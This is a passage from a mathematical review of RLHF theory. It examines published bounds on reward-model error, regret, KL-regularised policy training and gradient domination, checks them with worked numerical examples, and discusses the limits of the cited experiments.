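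A positive m requires bounded reward gaps. Luo and colleagues define m using the largest reward, but the largest gap can be twice that. In their experiments, rewards range from −2 to 2, so gaps reach 4, and the smallest curvature is 0.018 instead of the 0.105 their definition gives.

The fitted gaps must be bounded too, because the relevant curvature is evaluated at a point between the true gap and the fitted one. The proof restricts every weight to between −1 and 1, but a network this large can still produce enormous rewards unless the proof also clips the output. The borrowed approximation result specifies a width and a depth but doesn't limit the weights, so the proof doesn't show that the approximating network belongs to the restricted class. Extra layers could probably fix this.

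λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix of a graph in which each point is a response. A link joins every pair that labellers compared, with a weight equal to that pair's share of the data. λ is zero if the graph is disconnected, and small if a response is connected to the rest only by a low-weight link. With four responses and all six pairs compared equally often, λ is 2/3. Luo and colleagues give an example in which labellers compare the first response with the second and the second with the third t times each, but the third with the fourth only once. For t = 1,000, λ is about 0.00067, which makes the bound on Δ² about 1,000 times larger than when all pairs are compared equally often.

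λ can never exceed 2 divided by one less than the number of responses. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, so the theorem doesn't cover it in any useful way. The proof also treats the share of each pair as the same for every prompt.

### Clear preferences and regret

The policy in this analysis picks the response with the highest fitted reward. Its regret is the true reward it loses on average by not picking the best response. Errors in the fitted reward add no regret unless they change the top choice, which they rarely do when the best response has a much higher true reward than the others.

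Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. For any rival response and any t between 0 and ½, the share of prompts on which labellers prefer the best response with probability at most ½ + t must not exceed

c · t^(α/(1−α)).

A larger α, between 0 and 1, means clearer preferences. If the probability of preferring the best response is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across prompts, the condition holds with α = ½ and c = 2, so this probability is below 55% on at most 10% of prompts. With α = ¾ and the same c, it is below 55% on at most 0.025% of prompts.

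Under this condition they prove that the regret is at most of order (Δ²)^(1/(3−2α)). A shorter argument gives a better exponent. If the policy picks a wrong response, the fitted reward must rate it at least as highly as the best one. The loss is then at most the sum of the reward errors on those two responses. Averaging over prompts gives

regret ≤ √2 · Δ,

with no margin condition at all. For small errors this already beats the published bound whenever α is below ½. Adding the margin condition improves it further. Losses below a threshold η contribute at most η times the share of prompts with a rival that close, and larger losses contribute at most 2Δ²/η. The best choice of η gives a regret of order (Δ²)^(1/(2−α)).

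The table shows how many times more comparisons it takes to halve each regret bound, for ten inputs and s = 1, ignoring logarithms.

| α | Published bound | Shorter argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin condition) | 69 billion | 17 million |
| 0.5 | 17 million | 262,000 |
| 0.9 | 22,000 | 9,400 |
| Approaching 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Clear preferences help under either bound, but bounded rewards limit how clear preferences can be. If the reward gap between two responses never exceeds 4, neither is preferred more than 98.2% of the time, and α = 0.9 requires c above about 700. Larger gaps would allow a smaller c, but they would also shrink m, and the error bound is divided by m.

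### Experiments with two responses

Luo and colleagues tested the theory on simulated problems with ten inputs and two responses. The true reward for one response was a sine-like function of the prompt, and the reward for the other was the negative of that function. They trained networks 4 to 4,096 units wide and 3 to 13 layers deep on 16,384 comparisons, repeating the training 50 times for each size. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose, and a broad range of sizes in between did almost equally well. Two other reward functions gave the same pattern.

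They attribute the rise to estimation error. But plain deep networks are also harder to train, and the two causes cannot be distinguished from regret alone. The networks that performed well were thousands of times shallower than the theorem's formula requires.

A second experiment replaced the labellers' preference probabilities on 10% to 80% of the training comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%. Regret rose and varied more between runs. Even with 80% replaced, the best response wins most comparisons on average, since a 90% preference becomes about 58%. Unlimited data would therefore still identify the best response, so the added regret comes from the finite sample. This supports the advice to collect clear comparisons, though it does not test the exponents.

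### When training ends above the minimum

The proof uses the exact-minimiser assumption in one step. The fitted network's training loss cannot be higher than that of any other network in the class, so the proof drops the difference between its loss and that of the best approximating network. If training ends ε above the minimum, that difference can be as large as ε and has to stay. The bound on Δ² then grows by

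2ε / (mλ).

In the two-response experiments, λ = 2 and m = 0.018, so this is about 57ε. An ε of 0.01 allows Δ² = 0.57 and a regret of about 1.1, out of a possible 4. Cutting that regret tenfold requires an ε a hundred times smaller, and more data doesn't reduce it. In the earlier three-length example, ε was 0.084 at the local minimum. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which fits a policy by regression, keeps a separate term for this error.

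Engineers seldom know ε, but it is at most the training loss, because the loss cannot be negative. If training a large network brings the loss almost to zero, they have found a near-exact minimiser.

However, when labels are noisy, a near-zero training loss confirms the assumption only if the class is too flexible for the estimation bound to be informative. Suppose labellers disagree enough that even the true reward has an expected loss of 0.58. A network with a training loss near zero still has an expected loss of at least 0.58, so its two losses differ by about 0.58 or more. The bound on excess loss is twice the largest such difference in the class, so it is at least about 1.16. A reward model that gives every response the same score has an excess loss of only 0.11, so the bound cannot rule it out.

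### Online learning with an exact fit in every round

Online methods collect new comparisons as the policy improves, and their proofs often assume an exact fit in every round. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a simple version. In each round, a labeller compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The algorithm refits the reward to all the comparisons so far and then switches to the KL-regularised policy that is optimal for the new reward. It is greedy because it uses the fitted reward without adding a bonus for uncertain responses.

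Total regret, measured on the KL-regularised objective, provably grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T if the reward model is an exact maximum-likelihood fit over a finite class that contains the true reward. The proof also requires rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no response can be preferred to another more than 73% of the time.

Bounded rewards make an exploration bonus unnecessary. When rewards lie in an interval of length 1, the policy's probability for any response differs from the reference policy's by a factor of at most exp(1/β), so the policy keeps sampling every response that the reference policy does. The regret bound is proportional to this factor, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. It also includes a factor for how often a new comparison can still distinguish rewards that agreed on all the earlier ones.

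For a fixed data set, Wu and colleagues give an explicit sample size, which grows with the logarithm of the number of rewards in the class. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies it by about 660 million. Networks with a billion 16-bit weights form a finite class, but at β = 1 the formula requires about 130 trillion comparisons to come within 0.01 of the optimum, even when the data come from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues' experiments use linear rewards with six responses, and in them greedy sampling did about as well as methods with a bonus.

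An inexact fit weakens the guarantee more here than in the offline case. If the average training loss is ε above its minimum, the total loss over t comparisons is εt above its minimum, and the same argument then allows extra regret proportional to εT. For the regret bound to stay logarithmic, ε has to shrink roughly like 1/t, so after a million comparisons the average loss must be within about a millionth of its global minimum.

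*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves even faster learning by judging only the response that the fitted reward ranks first. Total online regret then stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, and offline regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The theorem again requires an exact minimiser and a class that contains the true reward. The class must also be compact, which for networks means bounded weights and outputs that vary continuously with them. Every reward in the class must rank its top response ahead of all others by some fixed margin.

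Under these conditions, there is some γ > 0 such that any reward that ranks the wrong response first on a noticeable share of prompts has an expected loss at least γ above the minimum. Once there are enough comparisons to detect a difference of γ, the exact minimiser almost certainly picks the right response. The compactness argument shows that γ exists but doesn't give its size. If γ = 0.01 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, every additional 9.3 million comparisons reduce the offline bound by a factor of about 2.7.

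The margin requirement is too strong for a neural class. Two rewards that differ everywhere by less than half the margin must have the same top response, so changing the weights continuously cannot change the top response. If the allowed weights form one connected set, such as all weights between −1 and 1, every network in the class already has the same top responses, so there is nothing to learn about which responses are best.

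However, it is enough for the true reward alone to have a margin. Every reward with a wrong top choice then differs from the true one by at least half the margin somewhere, and compactness again gives a positive γ. Kang's simulation meets this weaker condition, since the true reward had a margin of 0.27. The fitted class included a reward that tied all six responses, but regret was still close to zero well before round 100.

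Kang acknowledges that the simulation's optimiser was inexact, although the loss was convex. With a network, an ε well below γ would be harmless once the sample is large enough. An ε above γ could leave the wrong response ranked first in every round, and total regret would then grow in proportion to T.

### Low training error with high regret

A reward model can fit its training distribution perfectly and still lead to a bad policy, as the earlier example of the very long response showed. Lukas calls this combination of low training error and high regret an error-regret mismatch in a LessWrong post summarising a 2025 conference paper on the perils of optimising learned reward functions.

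The paper divides a policy's regret by the difference in return between the best and worst policies, so regret lies between 0 and 1. It measures a reward model's error as a fraction of the true reward's range. Given an error tolerance τ and a regret limit L, it calls a training distribution safe if, for every reward model whose average error on that distribution is at most τ, every policy that is optimal for the model has regret below L.

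A training distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its possible behaviour makes up less than a fraction τ of the training data. The proof uses a reward model that gives the maximum reward to everything this policy might do and is correct everywhere else. The model's average error is below τ, and the bad policy is optimal under it.

If at least 1/τ such policies have no behaviour in common, every training distribution is unsafe, because the policies' shares of it cannot all exceed τ. With τ = 0.01, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough. Lukas gives the example of an answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji.

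The paper extends the result to RLHF with a KL penalty. Data from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has a response with a low enough true reward and a small enough, but positive, probability under the reference policy. This holds even when the fitted preference probabilities are accurate on average.

For example, suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 0, and one bad response has a true reward of −2 and a reference probability of one in a million. A reward model assigns +2 to the bad response and the correct reward to every other response. Only about two in a million pairs include the bad response, so the model's expected loss is 0.000003 above the minimum. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for this reward model produces the bad response 99.8% of the time.

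An exact minimiser offers little protection against a bad response that appears in only two of every million comparisons. A data set of 100,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of not including the response at all, in which case its reward depends on extrapolation. The theorem of Luo and colleagues excludes this case through its condition on the comparison graph. However, a response this rare reduces λ to 0.000004 or less, which multiplies the error bound by at least 250,000.

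These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but Lukas does not establish how often real training finds one.

### When low error is enough

If the training distribution gives every state and action some probability, then a small enough error does guarantee low regret. For policies trained without a penalty, it is enough that

τ < ((1 − γ)/√2) · (range of returns / range of rewards) · (smallest training probability) · L,

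where γ is now the discount factor. Lukas and his co-authors show that this is within a factor of √2 of the best possible condition. With a single state, the discount factor and the ranges cancel. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and L = 0.1, the average error must then be below 0.00000007. With a penalty, they prove only that some positive tolerance makes the trained policy better than the reference policy, provided the reference policy was not already optimal.

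They also give an exact test for the case without a penalty. A distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies certain linear inequalities. Computing these inequalities requires the true reward, so the test works only in toy problems.

Bounded rewards and a strong KL penalty give a more practical guarantee. If the fitted rewards span a range G, the policy can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(G/β), and the average reward error on its responses is at most that factor times the average error on reference data. For G = 4, the factor is about 55 at β = 1, but 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1. In the example above, raising β to 1 leaves the bad response with a probability of about seven in a million.

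That factor is a worst case, but a bound can instead use the policy's actual shift from the training distribution. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) combines a coefficient for this shift with the reward model's training error. The bound applies only if the policy never produces anything that had zero probability in training.

Engineers can also refit the reward model to match the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals during policy training, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses resemble the policy's current ones. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires knowing how likely the starting policy was to write each training response, and it cannot correct the rewards of responses unlike any in the recorded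 comparisons.

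## Training a policy on the learned reward

The KL-regularised objective used to train the policy is strongly concave in the response probabilities but not in a language model's weights. Strong concavity in the probabilities limits the harm that small reward errors can do, but proofs about real training, which adjusts the weights, need further assumptions.

### The cost of a small reward error

Fix one prompt and let π(y) be the probability of response y. The KL-regularised objective is

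J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Only the second sum is curved. The second derivative of π·log π is 1/π, so the downward curvature of J along a direction v is β·Σ v(y)²/π(y). Since probabilities sum to 1, this is at least β·(Σ|v(y)|)². J is therefore strongly concave with constant β when the distance between two policies is the sum of absolute differences between their probabilities.

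Write π* for the closed-form solution given earlier:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference policy:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

This confirms that π* is the maximum, and any other policy loses exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Now let π̂ be the optimal policy for a learned reward r̂, and let w be the spread of the error r̂ − r, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. Write D for the distance between π̂ and π*. On the learned objective, strong concavity puts π* at least βD²/2 below π̂. Replacing the learned reward with the true one shifts the comparison between the two policies by at most wD/2. Hence

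J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ wD/2 − βD²/2 ≤ w²/(8β).

Halving the reward error cuts this bound to a quarter. With two responses, β = 1, a uniform reference policy and a true reward gap of 1, the optimal policy picks the better response 73.1% of the time. A learned gap of 1.2 raises that to 76.9%, with a loss of 0.0037. A learned gap of 1.4 raises it to 80.2%, with a loss of 0.0137, which is 3.7 times as much for twice the error. Both policies have a higher expected true reward than the optimal one, but their KL penalty increases by more than their reward does, and the loss is the difference between the two increases.

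The proof of the bound uses only one property of the KL penalty, its strong convexity. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for preferences that no single reward can express, such as cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In its setting, two policies compete, and a policy's shortfall against its strongest opponent is at most on the order of the squared error in the estimated preferences. This holds for any strongly convex penalty. Without one, the paper's argument gives only a bound proportional to the error itself. The preference model uses fixed features, so the result does not cover neural networks.

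The spread w is a worst case over every response, including those that no labeller compared. In the earlier example of the rare bad response, the reward model was wrong by 4 on a response with a reference probability of one in a million, and β was 0.1. The quadratic bound is 20, which is useless because the loss can never exceed w. The actual loss is 3.4. Squaring the error helps only when the error is small compared with β.

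### What changes when the policy has weights

Suppose the policy in the two-response example picks the better response with probability p = sigmoid(θ), where θ is a single weight. The slope of the objective in θ is p(1 − p)(1 − θ). The optimum at θ = 1 is the only stationary point, but the objective is not concave in θ, and its slope approaches zero as the policy becomes more confident in either response. At θ = −10, the objective is 1.31 below its maximum, but its slope is only 0.0005. Gradient domination would need a constant χ of at least 2,600 there, and no constant works for every θ.

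The quadratic bound holds for any convex class of policies, meaning a class that contains every mixture of its members, but it can fail too when the class is not convex. Suppose the architecture allows only two behaviours, choosing A 90% of the time or choosing B 90% of the time. If A is truly better by 0.01 but the reward model rates B higher by 0.01, the trained policy loses 0.008, compared with a quadratic bound of 0.00005. Making both gaps ten times smaller reduces the loss only tenfold, because the loss is proportional to the error.

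Neural policies do not generally form a convex class, because the average of two networks' output probabilities may not be the output of any network of the same size.

### Concave in frequencies

In tasks with several steps, the expected return is no longer concave, even for a policy stored as a table. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only if the agent turns right at both of two steps, and the agent turns right with probability p at the first step and q at the second. The expected return is p·q, the same product that made the two-weight reward non-convex. At p = q = 0 the gradient is zero even though the return is the lowest possible.

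Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, recover concavity by changing variables. They describe a policy by its state-action frequencies λ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of λ(s, a)·r(s, a), which is linear in the frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a convex set because the only constraints are that they are non-negative and that the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing λ(s, a) by the total visits to s recovers the policy. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues call this structure hidden convexity. It holds for any objective that is concave in the frequencies, including the return minus a KL penalty.

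For a language model, the states are partial texts and the actions are tokens, so the frequencies amount to the probabilities of whole responses. The KL-regularised objective is strongly concave in these probabilities. Each one is a product of the model's next-token probabilities, just as p and q are multiplied together.

Hidden convexity leads to gradient domination in a few steps. Let the policy's weights be θ, its frequencies λ, and the optimal frequencies λ*. Moving a small fraction t of the way from λ to λ* raises a concave objective by at least t times the gap to the optimum. Suppose that any change in the frequencies requires a change in the weights at most ℓ times as large. The weights then move by at most tℓD, where D is the diameter of the set of frequencies. The objective has to rise by t times the gap over that distance, so

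gap ≤ ℓD · (length of the gradient in θ).

This is strict gradient domination with χ = ℓD, so every stationary point is a global maximum. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues prove that the gap after k gradient steps is at most 4Lℓ²D²/(k + 1), where L is the smoothness constant. If the objective is strongly concave in the frequencies, the gap shrinks geometrically.

The assumptions are hard to meet. Weights and frequencies must correspond one to one, both must range over closed convex sets, and the constant ℓ must be finite. A table of action probabilities qualifies if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, which removes the trap at p = q = 0. A language model doesn't meet this condition because it always starts from a prompt, never from the middle of a response. A floor on every token's probability would keep ℓ finite, but with a floor of one in 100,000, a particular ten-token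 opening could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁵⁰, which would make ℓ at least on the order of 10⁵⁰.

A neural policy fails sooner, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the state-action frequencies. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues say their result may not hold for general softmax policies without further regularisation. Even for tabular policies, their bound on the number of steps for ordinary returns has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10 billion when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

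### Gradient dominance over a policy class

A different approach measures the gradient in the action probabilities and keeps the weights out of the assumption. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, consider a class Π of policies and write V(π) for a policy's expected total cost. The class satisfies variational gradient dominance if, for every π in Π,

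V(π) − (lowest V in Π) ≤ ν · max over π̃ in Π of ∇V(π)·(π − π̃) + ε_vgd.

The maximum is the largest improvement that a first-order approximation at π predicts from switching to another policy in the class. If π is worse than the best policy in the class by much more than ε_vgd, the approximation must predict a worthwhile improvement from some switch. The class need not contain the best policy overall.

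Older guarantees required the policy class to be closed under policy improvement, meaning that the improved version of any member is also a member. They also required coverage, meaning here that the optimal policy doesn't visit any state far more often than the starting distribution does. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025), shows that closure conditions imply variational gradient dominance. The new condition is strictly weaker than closure and coverage combined.

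Sherman and colleagues apply it to conservative policy iteration, an algorithm from 2002 that mixes a little of an improved policy into the current one in each round. After K rounds, the gap to the best policy in the class is at most

8(2ν² + 1)/((1 − γ)³K) + 2νε + ε_vgd,

where ε is the error in each round's search for an improved policy. The classical analysis gave a rate of 1/√K. With ν = 1 and γ = 0.99, bringing the first term down to 1, which is 1% of the largest possible total cost, takes 24 million rounds.

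The algorithm also has to store every network it has trained. Sherman and colleagues analyse three alternatives that keep at most two networks in memory, but their theorems for these require a convex policy class. All four algorithms rely on an optimiser that returns a nearly best policy for a new objective in every round. When the policy is a network, finding that policy is a non-convex problem in the weights, so the proofs assume that the optimiser can overcome the same difficulty that arises in ordinary training. The analyses of online reward learning did the same when they assumed an exact fit in every round.

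### Features that put the responses in the wrong order

Poor features can trap a policy even when it knows the true reward. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, a paper first presented in 2023, study a single prompt with four responses worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. The policy is log-linear. Each response has a vector of two features, the policy has two weights, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of the two vectors. (Direct preference optimisation has a convex loss for such policies.)

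In each of the three examples, the features point in four directions, which the table labels as compass points. Large weights pointing in one of these directions make the policy choose the response in that direction.

| North | East | South | West | Result of policy gradient | Result of natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

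Ordinary policy gradient follows the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights. In the second row, the responses worth 8 and 9 are opposite each other, and every route between them passes through a response worth 7 or 6. A policy that reaches the response worth 8 stays there. The gradient approaches zero while the policy's expected reward is still 1 below the best, so weak gradient domination holds only with an additive error of at least 1. In the other two rows, rewards never fall on the way to the best response.

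Natural policy gradient instead fits the rewards by least squares on the features and moves the weights along the fitted coefficients. Mei and colleagues prove that it finds the best response if and only if that response has the highest fitted reward. In the third row, the 8 has the highest fitted reward. Ordinary policy gradient succeeds if some linear function of the features ranks all the responses correctly and the features also meet a non-domination condition.

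The usual theory predicts success from approximation error, the distance between the true rewards and the closest linear fit. That error is between 14.2 and 14.6 in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. It is also larger than 3, the most that even the worst policy could lose.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Policy gradient can also be very slow even when it doesn't get stuck at a suboptimal point. The gradient of the expected reward is the average, over the policy's responses, of (reward − average reward) times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Its length is therefore at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of those log-probability gradients. If the policy's likely responses all get similar rewards, the objective is nearly flat.

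Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a lower bound on training time. They assume bounded rewards, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The time until the expected reward rises by any chosen amount is at least of order

(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3).

The bound applies to both the learned reward and the true one, and to any policy that computes next-token probabilities with a softmax, including a neural network. To prove it, Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Reducing the variance a thousandfold multiplies the lower bound by ten.

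Low reward variance matters little when every response has nearly the same reward, because the best attainable improvement in the KL-regularised objective is then only about the variance divided by 2β. It is harmful when the policy hardly ever produces a good response. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of one in a million, every other response has a reward of 0, and β = 0.05. The optimal policy produces the good response 99.8% of the time and improves the objective by 0.31. The initial slope in that response's log-odds is only one in a million, so gradient domination would require χ to be about 310,000.

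A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, so it does not measure how far apart the rewards are. For policies stored as tables, Razin and colleagues prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly. The second model gives a high reward to one good response but ranks most other pairs wrongly. They also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy.

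Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, for six passes over prompts from the UltraFeedback data set. ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, supplied the true reward in place of people. Five learned reward models differed in the share of their training prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth model kept ArmoRM's rankings exactly but squeezed the rewards together. All rewards were on the same overall scale.

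| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
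| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low reward variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's reward variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

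A second set of experiments used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters and policies with up to about 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

Natural policy gradient avoids the flat regions in theory, but Razin and colleagues point out that it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which is impractical for a large language model.

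### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The quadratic bound treats every reward error as a cost. During training, the effect of an error depends on which responses the policy is likely to produce. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for log-linear policies with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, where the features of different responses are perpendicular and of length 1, a response's score inside the softmax rises at the rate

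π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

Training makes a response with a below-average reward less probable, so an error that leaves its reward below the initial average is usually harmless. Errors on very improbable responses are also harmless, because their effect is proportional to π(y).

The optimal policy for the wrong reward produced the rare bad response 99.8% of the time, which seems to conflict with the second claim, but gradient training may never get near that optimum. Shang and colleagues' guarantee weakens quickly as training time T grows, because it requires the initial probability of the affected responses to shrink like exp(−10T) when features have length 1. Slow optimisation protects against rare errors for a while, but it also delays the discovery of rare good responses.

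Reward-model errors that help training involve mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 20%, and 79 bad ones each have reward −1 and probability 1%. At the start of training, the mediocre response's score rises about 17 times as fast as the best one's, and the probability of the best response falls at a relative rate of 3.8% per unit of time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, the probability of the best response initially rises by 2.1% per unit of time.

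Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training with this error. If q is the initial probability of the best response, training on the true reward takes time of order at least q^(−14/13) to escape the mediocre response, while training on the erroneous reward reaches the best response in time of order at most 1/q. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly as q shrinks and is only about 3 when q is one in a million, although the actual delay may be longer than the lower bound.

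By the same mechanism, giving a bad response a middling reward it doesn't deserve is enough to delay the policy's improvement, provided that response is initially more likely than the best one.

These findings suggest a more lenient measure of accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues tested it with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The lenient measure usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that increase stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it isn't a reliable way to choose a reward model.

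They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half marks for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach both. In some runs, though, half marks taught both instructions and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

### Training the reward and the policy together

So far the reward has stayed fixed during policy training. In online RLHF, the reward determines the policy, and the policy's responses become the data for the next reward. Gaur and colleagues treat this as a two-level problem. Let ω be the weights of the reward network and θ the weights of the policy. The aim is to maximise

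Φ(ω) = G(ω, θ*(ω)), where θ*(ω) maximises J(θ, ω).

J is the policy's expected return under the learned reward, without a KL penalty, and G measures how well the reward predicts labellers' choices on that policy's responses. The gradient of Φ depends on how the best policy changes with the reward, which is expensive to compute. Gaur and colleagues avoid this by allowing a suboptimal policy and penalising its shortfall:

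Φ_σ(ω) = max over θ of [G(ω, θ) − (J(θ*(ω), ω) − J(θ, ω))/σ].

The gradient now needs only two trained policies, one that maximises J and one that maximises J + σG. (The published formula reverses the sign of the penalty, but its definition of the second policy matches the version here.) A small σ keeps the gradient within order σ of the original problem's gradient, but dividing by σ magnifies any error in the two policies.

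Gaur and colleagues define G as the average probability that the reward model gives to labellers' choices, whereas Bradley-Terry training uses the average log-probability. If three in four labellers prefer A to B, the average log-probability is highest when A's reward exceeds B's by 1.10. The average probability is 0.25 + 0.5s, where s is the predicted probability of A, so it keeps rising with this gap in reward. The best fit is the largest gap the bounds on the reward allow, so even a global optimum exaggerates the preference.

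To reach a global optimum, they assume that for some μ > 0 and every ω,

√μ · (Φ* − Φ(ω)) ≤ ‖∇Φ(ω)‖,

where Φ* is the highest value of Φ. They call this weak gradient domination, but it has no additive error, so it is the strict form. An ordinary network violates it when all its weights are zero. As with the two-weight reward at the origin, the gradient of Φ is zero there, whatever the policy does, although a better reward exists whenever labellers have any consistent preference. The theorem would have to exclude such points from the allowed weights, and the proof would have to show that training avoids them.

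The assumptions about the policy are also hard to satisfy. One requires that moving the policy's weights in any direction change its action probabilities by at least some minimum amount, but a transformer has millions of directions that barely change them. Another requires the distance from the best weights to be at most a constant times the shortfall in return. A smooth function is flat at an interior maximum, so weights 0.001 away reduce the return by only about a millionth, and no constant satisfies the assumption close to the maximum.

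Under these assumptions, the theorem bounds the squared gap (Φ* − Φ)² by ε plus error floors, using on the order of ε^(−7/2) samples. This is the product of the orders of three counts: ε^(−1/2) reward updates, 1/ε policy steps per reward update, and 1/ε² samples per policy step. The number of samples scales as the inverse seventh power of the gap itself, so halving the gap takes 128 times as many samples.

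The floors come from the limits of the networks and do not shrink with more data. One is of order D⁷/m^(1/6), where D is the depth and m the width of the network that estimates action values. With three layers and all constants set to 1, reducing this term to 0.01 would take about 10³² neurons per layer.

### Tests of gradient domination

Gaur and colleagues do not test their assumption on a network. Sherman and colleagues come closer, although they trained their policies on known costs. They trained neural policies in four small environments, two classic control tasks and two simplified Atari games, with ten random seeds each. At every round they estimated ν by dividing the current gap by the largest predicted saving, which they found by training a second network. The estimates stayed moderate throughout and fell to about 1 or below as training converged.

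This is encouraging for ν, but the experiment can't measure ε_vgd, because Sherman and colleagues measured each gap from the lowest cost that the same run reached. A run that ended in a bad local optimum would therefore still produce a small ν, and the whole shortfall would be counted in ε_vgd. They report that runs on the control tasks always reached the global minimum and that local optima matter only in the two games.

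Engineers could run a similar check on a reward network by measuring, at each checkpoint, the gap between the training objective and its best known value, then dividing that gap by the length of the objective's gradient. They would need to take the best value from many runs, because a gap measured from a single run's end point would not show how far that end point falls short. Starting some runs near known traps, such as very small weights, would make the test harder to pass by luck.
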